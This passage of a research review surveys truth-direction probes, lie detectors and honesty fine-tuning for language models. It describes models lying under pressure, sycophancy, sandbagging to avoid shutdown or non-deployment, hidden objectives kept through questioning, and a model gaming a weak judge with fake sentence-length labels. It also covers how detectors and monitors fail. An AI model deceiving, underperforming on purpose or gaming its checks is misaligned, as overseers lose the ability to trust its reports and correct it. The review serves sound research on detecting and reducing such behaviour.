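Some of the gain probably comes from style, since a probe fitted to TruthfulQA can learn that its true answers often open with a negation. Strong steering also made the model reply "I have no comment" more often. Li and colleagues therefore tested the same directions, without refitting them, on three other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. These gains are small, but starting answers with "No" would hardly help a model choose the right name or date.

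*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards honesty using a direction extracted from just 50 scenarios. In each scenario, the prompt tells the model that it made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw while reviewing code, and the affected user then asks about it. One version of the prompt ends by telling the model to report truthfully, and the other ends by telling it to deflect. To find the direction, the researchers averaged the activations over each response and used logistic regression to separate honest responses from dishonest ones.

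Two methods steered only the tokens that fell on the dishonest side of the boundary. The fixed-point method moved these tokens to a fixed point on the honest side, and the mirror method reflected them across the boundary. On MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure, the fixed-point method raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror method raised it to 75.5%. The fixed-point method also reduced the model's general abilities, which the mirror method largely preserved.

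This is an impressive result for 50 scenarios, but being honest meant admitting a mistake in all of them, so the examples fit "admits mistakes" as well as "is honest". The improvement on MASK suggests that the direction is broader, since many of the lies in that benchmark don't involve the model's own mistakes. Herbster and colleagues note that other researchers have found steering weaker than prompting or fine-tuning. They attribute much of the difference between those findings and their own to better training data and a careful choice of layer.

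### When is a direction a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for a language model's beliefs inside the model, because bets can reveal what people believe but a model has no reason to want the winnings. Some critics say that a system trained only to predict text cannot have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's training goal does not determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth, at least some of the time, because doing so helped them reproduce.

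They set four requirements for calling a representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Requirement | Meaning | Evidence on truth directions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about things the model is in a position to know | Strong for simple facts, weaker for counting and long sums |
| Coherence | It respects logic, for instance by giving a statement and its negation opposite values | Poor in early layers, better in middle layers and more capable models |
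| Uniformity | It works the same way across subjects | Mixed, since directions vary with the task and the wording |
| Use | The model relies on it when deciding what to write | Good, since steering changes answers |

No single requirement is enough. The affirmative probe in the toy example is accurate on its training data, but it combines truth with something else. Alice's opinions are coherent and the plausibility direction changes what the model writes, but neither is the same as truth. Current truth directions meet all four requirements to some extent in simple factual sentences, so it is reasonable to call them belief-like there. It is much less clear that a model has one such representation for everything it can discuss.

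Models' answers also suggest that models have something like beliefs. Ren and colleagues asked models about the same fact in several ways, and larger models gave consistent answers more often.

Even a direction that fully met all four requirements would show only what the model represents as true. Where that representation is wrong, steering along the direction would make the model repeat the error more reliably.

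## How far does a detector of falsehood carry beyond its training examples?

A truth direction found with a few hundred statements about cities has little practical value if it works only on statements about cities. Developers most want to catch errors and lies that nobody has labelled yet, so they need probes that transfer to new kinds of examples. Going from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary is a fairly small change. Recent studies have tested larger ones, including training a probe on plain statements of fact and testing it on lies that a model tells under pressure.

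### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected true and false statements of five kinds.

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
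| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

The researchers used 4,000 ethical examples from an existing dataset. For each other kind, they used about 1,200 examples that a Google model wrote and they filtered by hand.

They also built two sets of lies. The first concerns sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Llama-3.3-70B answered multiple-choice science questions, and the team recorded its answers as its beliefs. The model then got the same questions from a user with an invented biography, such as a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley, who suggested an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the team counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a case in which the same user suggested the model's original answer and the model gave it. Because the model agrees with the user in both cases, a probe can't find the lie by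 detecting agreement.

In the second set, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user has asked for false statements, they label the true ones as lies.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was fitted to. Probes also transferred well among the five kinds of truth; one fitted to definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on both sets of lies. A probe fitted to the expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank them backwards. A single probe fitted to all the datasets did well on each one.

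The probes' score of 0.55 on expectation-inverted lies suggests that they learned to track both literal truth and whether the model was doing what the user asked. Tracking only literal truth would have given a score close to 0, because the labels in that dataset are the reverse of literal truth, and tracking only obedience would have given a score close to 1. In most of the training data the user says "Please tell me a fact", so a true reply is also an obedient one, and the labels can't separate the two. Similarly, the labels for Jayabahu's probe couldn't separate truth from the prescribed answer. The joint probe gets both datasets right, so it isn't following literal truth alone.

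### Why a failed transfer proves so little

Ying and colleagues point out that a general truth direction may exist even if a probe fitted to one dataset doesn't find it. Earlier researchers had often taken a probe's failure to transfer to other datasets as evidence that models have several separate notions of truth.

Suppose a model's first activation is 1 for true statements about cities, −1 for false ones and 0 for moral judgements, while its second is 1 for true moral judgements, −1 for false ones and 0 for statements about cities. A probe fitted to the statements about cities has weights (1, 0), so it gives every moral judgement a score of 0 and does no better than guessing on them. But a probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both sets perfectly.

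The example also shows that a "general direction" may be only the sum of unrelated directions, as (1, 1) is. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, which leaves plenty of room for such sums, and Ying and colleagues consider this possibility. They also tested their joint probe only on new examples from datasets it had trained on. Its success shows that one direction can work for all the kinds of lies in those datasets, but doesn't establish that it would detect a new kind.

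Probes transferred among the five kinds of truth without joint training, so the five must have more in common than this. But what they share may not be truth, because the empirical statements, like Marks and Tegmark's, are widely known and uncontroversial, and so can't be used to distinguish truth from common belief either.

To find out how much different kinds of truth share, Ying and colleagues erased from the activations whatever a linear probe could use to recognise one kind, then fitted new probes. The new probes still worked on the kinds they were fitted to, so those kinds did not all depend on the erased direction. Some transfers between kinds failed after the erasure, while others still worked. Directions that each work on three to six of the datasets best explain this pattern. The team concludes that truth directions range from ones that work almost everywhere to ones that work on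 a single dataset.

### Which probes transfer

One might expect two probes to transfer to each other if their weights point the same way. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For most pairs of datasets it was close to 0, even when transfer was excellent. Ying and colleagues got much better predictions from a version that takes into account how the activations vary:

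cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which shows how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Suppose one probe has weights (1, 5) and another has (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But if the first activation has a variance of 1 and the second only 0.0001, the second hardly affects any score. The two probes then rank statements almost identically, and the new measure gives 0.995. Real activations are similarly uneven. Nearly all the variation in this data falls along fewer than 100 directions.

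A linear fit on the new measure accounts for 98% of the variation in transfer scores (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This explains why probes that look unrelated can still agree. The measure is less useful for predicting whether a detector will work on a new kind of lie, because one of the two probes has to be fitted to labelled examples of that kind, and the detector could be tested directly on those examples.

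### Sycophancy after post-training

Post-training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes fitted to four kinds of truth (all but ethical) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 8B and 70B Llama models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the post-trained versions. The AUROC also fell in the Qwen models, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

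Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models, but this is speculative because they did not test whether moving the representation changes the behaviour. A probe fitted to an assistant using a few hundred labelled facts will probably miss the assistant's sycophantic lies, so the training data should include labelled examples of those too.

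The team also tested whether the directions affect what a model writes. They steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one dataset raised the log-odds of the right answer by 0.05 on average, increasing the odds by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07, reducing the odds by about 7%.

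Both effects are small, and the test favoured the specific directions, most of which came from factual datasets. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. A direction can be good at detecting falsehood across many subjects but bad at reducing it, though it is too early to conclude that general truth directions can't steer models.

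### When refitting the probe does not help

All these failures could come from the probe. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, investigated whether the model also contributes. They altered statements in ways that shouldn't affect how well a reader can judge their truth. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them to sound like Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have."

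The crucial step was to fit new probes to the altered statements. If an old probe fails on misspelled text, it may have learned something specific to correctly spelled text. That explanation doesn't apply to a new probe trained and tested on misspelled text, so if the new probe also does badly, the activations probably separate true from false less clearly when the text is misspelled.

Haller and colleagues measured how unusual each statement was to a model by its perplexity:

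PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens in the statement, and P is the probability the model gives to each token uᵢ, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

The researchers fitted more than 2,000 probes to ten models, using four datasets. On unaltered statements about simple facts, probes for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. As the alterations raised perplexity, scores fell for both linear probes and small neural networks. They also fell when the researchers asked the model directly whether each statement was true. Scores were no more robust on questions that the model had answered correctly in a normal test. Larger models were not clearly more robust either. With the neural-network probes, scores for the 70-billion-parameter Llama fell more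 sharply than those for smaller Llama models.

Two of the alterations show the difference between a bad probe and a bad representation. Refitting a neural-network probe to negated statements restored its performance, so the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found with "not" came from the trained probe. Refitting did not restore performance on translated statements. Translation lowered the scores sharply but hardly changed perplexity, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation.

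Despite these results, the model may still have the knowledge. The probes read only the last token of each statement, and the relevant information may be elsewhere. A typo in a name can also make a statement hard for a person to judge, and translation software makes mistakes. But the results are still a problem for specifying truth with a few labels. Labels can pick out a distinction that a model already makes, but the model may make it clearly for "Paris is in France" and only weakly for the same claim in another form.

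### Perfect transfer with another cause

A detector can also transfer well without having learned anything about truth. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) made two versions of each of five small models: an "honest" one fine-tuned on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and a "dishonest" one fine-tuned on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then fitted probes to tell the two versions' activations apart.

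In four of the five models, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers. The same probes scored between 0.993 and 1.000 on exam questions in subjects such as biology, philosophy and physics. These results alone would suggest that the probes had found a direction for dishonesty that holds across subjects.

But the probes were comparing two different models. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes could tell these copies apart too, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer. Fine-tuning leaves a trace in the activations whatever the data contain. A probe that detects this trace would transfer perfectly to new subjects, because it only has to identify which copy is running.

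Zolfaghari argues that honesty is largely separate from the trace left by fine-tuning, because the direction that distinguishes the honest and dishonest versions of the model is nearly perpendicular to the one that distinguishes the two control copies. This is weak evidence, because each pair of fine-tuned models may have its own trace, so the two directions could be perpendicular even if neither had anything to do with honesty.

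When Zolfaghari reworded the TruthfulQA questions, the probes' scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. It would be strange for a real dishonesty direction to survive a move from superstitions to physics but not a change of wording, and almost as strange for a trace of fine-tuning to do so. The rewording test used adapters whose training settings may have differed from the main experiment's, which could explain some of the drop. The control is more useful than the main result, and any study that compares a truthful model with a separately trained untruthful one needs a similar control.

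### Probes from contrasting instructions

Instead of comparing two models, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues gave one model two instructions in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Their training data were simple factual statements, each following an instruction to be honest or to deceive. They cut the last five words of each statement and trained the probe on the five tokens before the cut. To check a new reply, they averaged the probe's scores over all the reply's tokens.

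Labelling replies by whether the model was told to deceive takes very little work, because nobody has to judge each reply. But the labels fit "has been told to deceive" as well as they fit "is deceiving", so a detector trained on them could learn either concept. If it learns the first, it might miss a model that lies without being told to.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the published code. The code set the threshold for flagging a reply using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a whole reply by its average score. After they corrected this, the detection rate on role-playing lies fell from 96% to 73.2%. A detector can rank replies well and still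 be unreliable when someone has to choose a threshold for flagging them.

### Do the test models believe what they deny?

Testing a lie detector requires real lies. Researchers often fine-tune a model to produce false statements and count those as lies. But as Cooney and colleagues explain, a model fine-tuned to call the sky green may now believe it, or may produce the words by reflex, and neither would be a lie. They reviewed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of their outputs.

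They therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they reply. One believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, it reasons that it knows the gender but should deny it, then replies that it has no information. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, "je suis allée".

The translation is a good test because the model needs the belief to do it but isn't asked about the belief. On new tasks of this kind, the models trained to hold a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with the other. A model could hold the belief and still score below 100%, because a reply can often avoid gender altogether. Another model, which deliberately does badly at maths in English, reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

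Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. The first was Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, and the second was their own probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?" The third was a classifier that detects a pattern in the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after a reply. The fourth was another language model that reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning. For comparison, they also used lies that a prompt instructed or pressured models to tell.

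The table gives median scores for the first three. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from contrasting instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
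| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies is well above chance, so its balanced accuracy of only 0.52 means that its threshold for flagging a lie was wrong for these models. Setting the threshold properly would require labelled lies from the model under test.

The two probes also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to keep the secret about gender, the first probe still did no better than guessing, so it could not detect this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning the model to lie had weakened that probe.

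The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies for which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. This circularity is hard to avoid because researchers must show what a model believes before they can prove it is lying, so their tests can include only lies that some method already exposes.

Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at identifying prompted lies from more capable models. Training the first probe on more varied data made little difference to its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies, which went from 0.84 to 0.81.

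### Fine-tuning a model to report its own lies

Fine-tuning changes far more of a model than a probe can read, so a fine-tuned detector might learn a broader concept of lying than a probe does. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a project with Anthropic, tested this with about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. In some settings, a model denied a fact that it had stated when asked neutrally. In others, it played chess badly because the prompt threatened to shut it down for playing too well, or it copied an answer marked with a star and then invented a reason for choosing it.

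One study fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about a transcript. Each run used about 5,000 training examples from half of the lie types and tested the models on the other half.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3 before fine-tuning | 0.60 |
| After fine-tuning, on lie types in the training data | 0.95 |
| After fine-tuning, on other lie types | 0.70–0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B with only a prompt, on its own lies | 0.98–0.99 |

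On new lie types, the fine-tuned detectors barely beat the same models with a good prompt. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Neither further training nor combining several lie types closed the gap on new ones, although other researchers have had some success mixing dozens of datasets. The models therefore learned to recognise particular kinds of lie from a few hundred labels, but did not learn to recognise lying in general even from thousands.

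Detectors transferred to cases that resembled their training examples. A detector trained on examples of a model falsely denying that it could make ASCII art also caught models that deliberately played chess badly, since in both cases the model pretends to be less able than it is. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, such as the star's influence. In that case its invented reason isn't a lie, and labelled examples can't teach the model to report one. Some apparent lies may be reflexes, as when an unsure model defers to a confident user. Finally, a model playing a company spokesman may have different beliefs in that role, as Smith and colleagues had warned.

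In each of these cases, the errors come from the labels as well as the detector. When GPT-5 reviewed the original labels with full information about each case, it changed about 25% of them. A detector that scores 0.95 on such data has learned to reproduce the labellers' judgements, including any consistent mistakes. This makes the experiment a less decisive test of whether fine-tuning can teach the concept of lying, but a realistic one, because anyone who curates examples of dishonesty will face the same kind of doubtful cases.

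The prompted Qwen model shows that a large model may already have a usable concept of lying without being given examples. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. This may be partly because a model playing a character stays in character when someone addresses it directly.

### Judges that check the facts

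The strongest recent detectors rely mostly on the text. In Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a month-long competition, teams built lie detectors for models with 27 billion to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led for most of the month and finished second on the public leaderboard.

Its main detector used a small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a plain list of claims and decided whether the reply was honest or deceptive. It made this decision twice, with the two options in opposite orders, to cancel out any preference for the first option. This method averaged an AUROC of 0.926, and adding information from inside the suspect model raised that only to 0.945. The organisers' three baseline probes averaged between 0.57 and 0.64.

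EleutherAI's probes were unreliable outside their training data. The team tested five of them on 28 datasets, and each probe rated honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones on at least one dataset. The researchers think the probes found real signals whose meaning changes with the situation. In their final entry, they used a probe only when the suspect model had used tools and the judge had found no claims to check.

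A further experiment suggests that the judge was not detecting lies. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave every question the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest, but its wording gives no clue to which is which. Three judges still told the two groups apart, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether the judge could answer the question itself worked better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from much the same text, so a question that one can answer, another usually can too.

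The judges were therefore using their own knowledge to estimate what the suspect knew. This works well for lies about common facts, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that the detectors in an earlier benchmark were weakest when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie. Checking a reply against known facts is also close to what one would want from a test of truthfulness, as opposed to honesty. But a judge, like a labelling model, will approve any mistake it shares with the model it is judging. EleutherAI also acknowledges that when the suspect knows much more than the judge, it is unclear what the judge could check the answer against.

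## Does training a model to be honest on a small set change how it behaves elsewhere?

A lie detector can flag a false answer but doesn't supply the true one, so developers would rather fine-tune a model to tell the truth. They can't write an example for every subject the model might lie about, so fine-tuning works only if honesty learned in a few situations carries over to others.

### Eighty texts about values

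In an early experiment, Solaiman and Dennison tried this with values instead of truth (*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, 2021). They chose eight sensitive topics and wrote down the position GPT-3 should take on each. For example, it should treat attractiveness as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards of beauty. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 questions that a professional writer had answered in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy of the questions were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. Only ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", addressed topics on which the model had done badly.

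People who didn't know which model had written an answer rated how well it matched the intended position. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the originals on all eight topics. The effect was largest in the biggest models, which had up to 175 billion parameters. On most tests of general ability, the largest model stayed within 1% of its original score.

To see whether any good writing would have the same effect, Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. This made the answers less toxic, but not by as much as the 80 texts did. The comparison somewhat favours the 80 texts, because only they shared the test's question-and-answer format.

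All the test questions were about the same eight topics as the training examples, so the ratings are evidence that training on a few examples can carry over to new questions on those topics, but not that it can carry over to new topics. Results were more mixed when the models completed phrases such as "She was very". The original models' most common words for women included "Mom" and a slur. The fine-tuned models used "Independent", but also "Tomboy".

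### Teaching a model what it doesn't know

A dataset for honesty has to fit what its model knows, whereas developers could use the same 80 texts for any model. *Alignment for Honesty* defines an honest model as one that answers the questions it knows and admits when it doesn't know. In one example, a user asks who wrote a paper about language models. Before training, the model invents the answer "Jacob Devlin et al. in 2019". After training, it apologises and says that it can't answer. The paper reports that honesty increased markedly on its own measures, with no loss on other tasks.

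Training a better-informed model on this apology would teach it to withhold something it knew. The example also fits a different concept, "decline questions about obscure papers", which would often give the right result.

A model can also state how likely its answer is to be right. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 and Mistral models answer questions, then used a stronger language model to grade the answers. They trained an adapter on each model to predict the grades. Their main runs used about 20,000 graded answers from 16 benchmarks, but they report that 1,000 were enough to beat methods that require no training, such as asking the model for its confidence.

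The models answered MMLU exam questions both with the usual answer options and without them, writing their own answers. On the written version, more accurate models were no better calibrated when simply asked for their confidence. Even the best of these was far worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than the weakest fine-tuned model.

A small classifier that read the unmodified model's last layer worked well enough for multiple-choice questions, but for written answers the training had to change the model itself. The training also had to penalise the model for drifting from its original predictions. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 29.9 percentage points without this penalty and 10.8 with it. The penalty made little difference to how well the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones (AUROC 0.702 without it and 0.716 with it).

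Kapoor and colleagues report that the models' estimates of whether their answers were correct carried over to new types of questions and new tasks. They also found that capable models could learn to predict whether another model's answers were correct without access to that model's activations. The models may therefore have learned to judge answers, not to examine their own knowledge. That is still useful for truthfulness, since a user wants to know whether an answer is right. But the estimate is separate from the answer, so a model can still make a claim that it gives a 20% chance of being true.

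### Admitting mistakes, then admitting more

Other researchers have trained models to report on their own honesty. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) does this with 770 short conversations, built from 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects. The model answers a question in each conversation, and half of the answers are false. The user then asks whether it lied, and the model learns to admit the lie or to confirm that its answer was true.

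The test differed from the training data much more than the tests in the earlier studies did. Each model carried out a task, in some cases with a hidden objective, and an interrogator then questioned it. The team scored the interrogations by F1, which is 1 if the interrogator identifies every model with a hidden objective and wrongly accuses none. GPT-4.1 lied under questioning, and its interrogations scored 0. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.98, and the model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, compared with none before.

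According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, a newsletter that reviews new research, the method also worked in three of four tasks when the model could confess a decoy objective instead of its hidden one. But training changed only what the models said about their hidden objectives, which they continued to pursue.

Training GPT-4.1 only on the honest reports, without the lies that came before them, had almost no effect on later tests. The model already told the truth when asked about its answers to the training questions, so those examples had no dishonesty to correct. Presumably, training the model to lie created the dishonesty that the reports then corrected. A dataset for honesty therefore needs examples in which the honest answer differs from the one the model would otherwise give.

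Chaurasia, Tan and Li found in *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that training models on lies leads them to make more factual mistakes on questions similar to those in the training data. This is unsurprising when half of the training answers are false.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025), Anthropic compared many ways of making models honest. The researchers used 32 test models with different forms of dishonesty, including some they had trained to lie about particular facts. They fine-tuned these models on honest replies in unrelated situations. In one training example, the system prompt tells the assistant to act as a car mechanic and dismiss grinding brakes as normal wear. When a user asks whether it has any deceptive goals, the assistant discloses the instruction. Two of the datasets contain about 10,000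 conversations each.

Fine-tuning raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%, so the examples account for only part of the 38-point increase. According to the newsletter, steering did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning, as did fine-tuning a separate honest persona. A gain of 25 points on unrelated lies is substantial, but the fine-tuned models still failed to be honest in about half of cases.

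Tests on models trained to lie may also overstate how well honesty training works. Basani, Tan and Li, in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, studied models trained to follow a secret instruction hidden in the user's prompt. Self-report fine-tuning could erase this behaviour, so a model might seem to have become honest when it had only stopped doing the thing it was supposed to hide. Cooney and colleagues had raised a related doubt, that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

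### A separate report, rewarded for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced a way to train models, without a curated dataset, to report honestly when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists what a good answer should have done, whether its answer did each of these things, and any uncertainties. Another language model judges the confession and rewards it only for honesty. This reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep its reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it.

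A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), argues that honesty should be the easiest way to earn the second reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the program that checks it, cheating earns more on average. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time. But the model can easily point to where it cheated, so the judge should accept an honest confession more often, and honesty earns more.

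One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the real length, and the judge became worse at noticing wrong lengths as training continued. The same judge also rewarded the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted to the wrong lengths in nearly all of them. Even a poor judge can check a sentence's length once a confession identifies that sentence as wrong.

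The judge doesn't need correct answers prepared in advance, so OpenAI can train confessions alongside its ordinary training tasks. This method relies on the judge's ability to recognise an honest report instead of on a few hundred examples. If the judge makes a mistake, it may repeat it in every task it grades, whereas a curator's mistakes stay in the dataset, where someone can find them.

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after training, using tests unlike the training tasks. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to list the misbehavior as a failure. Before training, it had often said it was unsure.

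The exception was sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. In one test, the prompt included a warning that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. On this test, the model seemed to confess less often after training than before. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not clearly say it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, but the motive distinguishes sandbagging from an ordinary mistake.

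It is doubtful that the training made confessions more honest. OpenAI's researchers looked for confessions that deliberately left something out and found none before or after training. The remaining errors came from confusion or ambiguity. The trained model may simply have become more thorough, which is a useful but different improvement. A better test would use a model that lies in its confessions before training.

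Confessions also have a fixed structure, so a model may answer every question in the report honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a response to the follow-up, raises a more serious objection. A judge can easily check an admission of cheating because it points to the evidence. If a model says "this is fine", the judge has to check the whole answer, which is too hard in the cases where the method is supposed to help. In those cases, honesty is no longer the easiest way to earn the reward.

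### Facts that models suppress

Models developers trained to censor certain topics offer a more natural test than models researchers trained to lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models whose weights are public. When asked how government policies have affected Uyghur culture, Qwen3-32B usually praises the government for protecting it. Occasionally it describes restrictions on language and religion instead, which suggests that the model contains this information.

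The team had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using ten to choose their methods and the other 90 for the final test. They extracted more than 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and had another model verify the facts.

This test compares answers with facts, unlike the MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues, so a wrong answer could reflect ignorance as well as dishonesty. But if a model gets more facts right after training that did not supply them, this is good evidence that it had been suppressing them.

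None of the honesty datasets mentioned the sensitive topics. The table shows the main ones, with Alpaca for comparison. The team fine-tuned on at most 5,000 examples from each.

| Dataset | What the model learns to write | Examples available |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | A disclosure of harmful instructions, when a user asks about them | 10,000 |
| Follow-up | An admission that its previous reply was misleading | 9,930 |
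| Follow-up, split personality | A judgement of whether its previous reply was honest, as some were | 9,175 |
| Responses, split personality | An honest answer despite an instruction to deceive | 601 |
| Alpaca | Answers to ordinary requests | 10,000 |

The first two come from Anthropic's study. The split-personality sets come from *Split Personality Training*, a project that trained a model to review its own replies in the voice of a second, honest persona.

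The third dataset did best on the ten tuning questions, so the team used it for the final test. It is the only follow-up set in the table where the right response is sometimes "yes, that was honest", so a model can't fit it by always confessing. That may be why it worked best, but ten questions are too few to be sure, and the datasets differ in other ways.

For the final test, the team took ten answers to each question and counted a fact as uncovered if more answers stated it correctly than contradicted it. Fine-tuning raised the share of facts uncovered from 26% to 73% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two main models. Qwen3-32B improved less.

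The fine-tuned model still omitted or contradicted about a quarter of the facts, and no method completely eliminated false answers. The starting scores also depend on how the team chose the questions. The team preferred questions that models sometimes answered correctly to questions that models always refused, and says that using the always-refused questions would have lowered the starting scores considerably.

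The facts must have come from the models themselves. Datasets with answers written by Qwen models generally worked better than those with answers written by Claude, so the gain did not depend on copying a Western model. This is one of the clearest cases of a dataset drawing out knowledge that a model already had.

### A disposition to be honest, or a habit of confessing?

These gains have two main explanations. Fine-tuning may select a general disposition to be honest, which the model could already adopt after pretraining. Or it may teach a narrow habit of owning up when someone asks about the model's conduct. The training data fit both explanations because the honest reply in most of the examples is an admission.

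A habit of confessing does not easily explain the results on censored topics. The questions were about historical and political events, and learning only to say "my previous reply was misleading" would not explain why a model described those events more accurately. In *Spilling the Beans*, a model that confessed to everything could not have reached an F1 score of 0.98, because it would have claimed hidden objectives it did not have.

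In Anthropic's tests of fine-tuned lie detectors, even thousands of examples failed to teach models to recognise lying in general, so 770 conversations about school subjects are unlikely to have taught a broad concept of honesty from nothing. They more plausibly selected one that the model already had.

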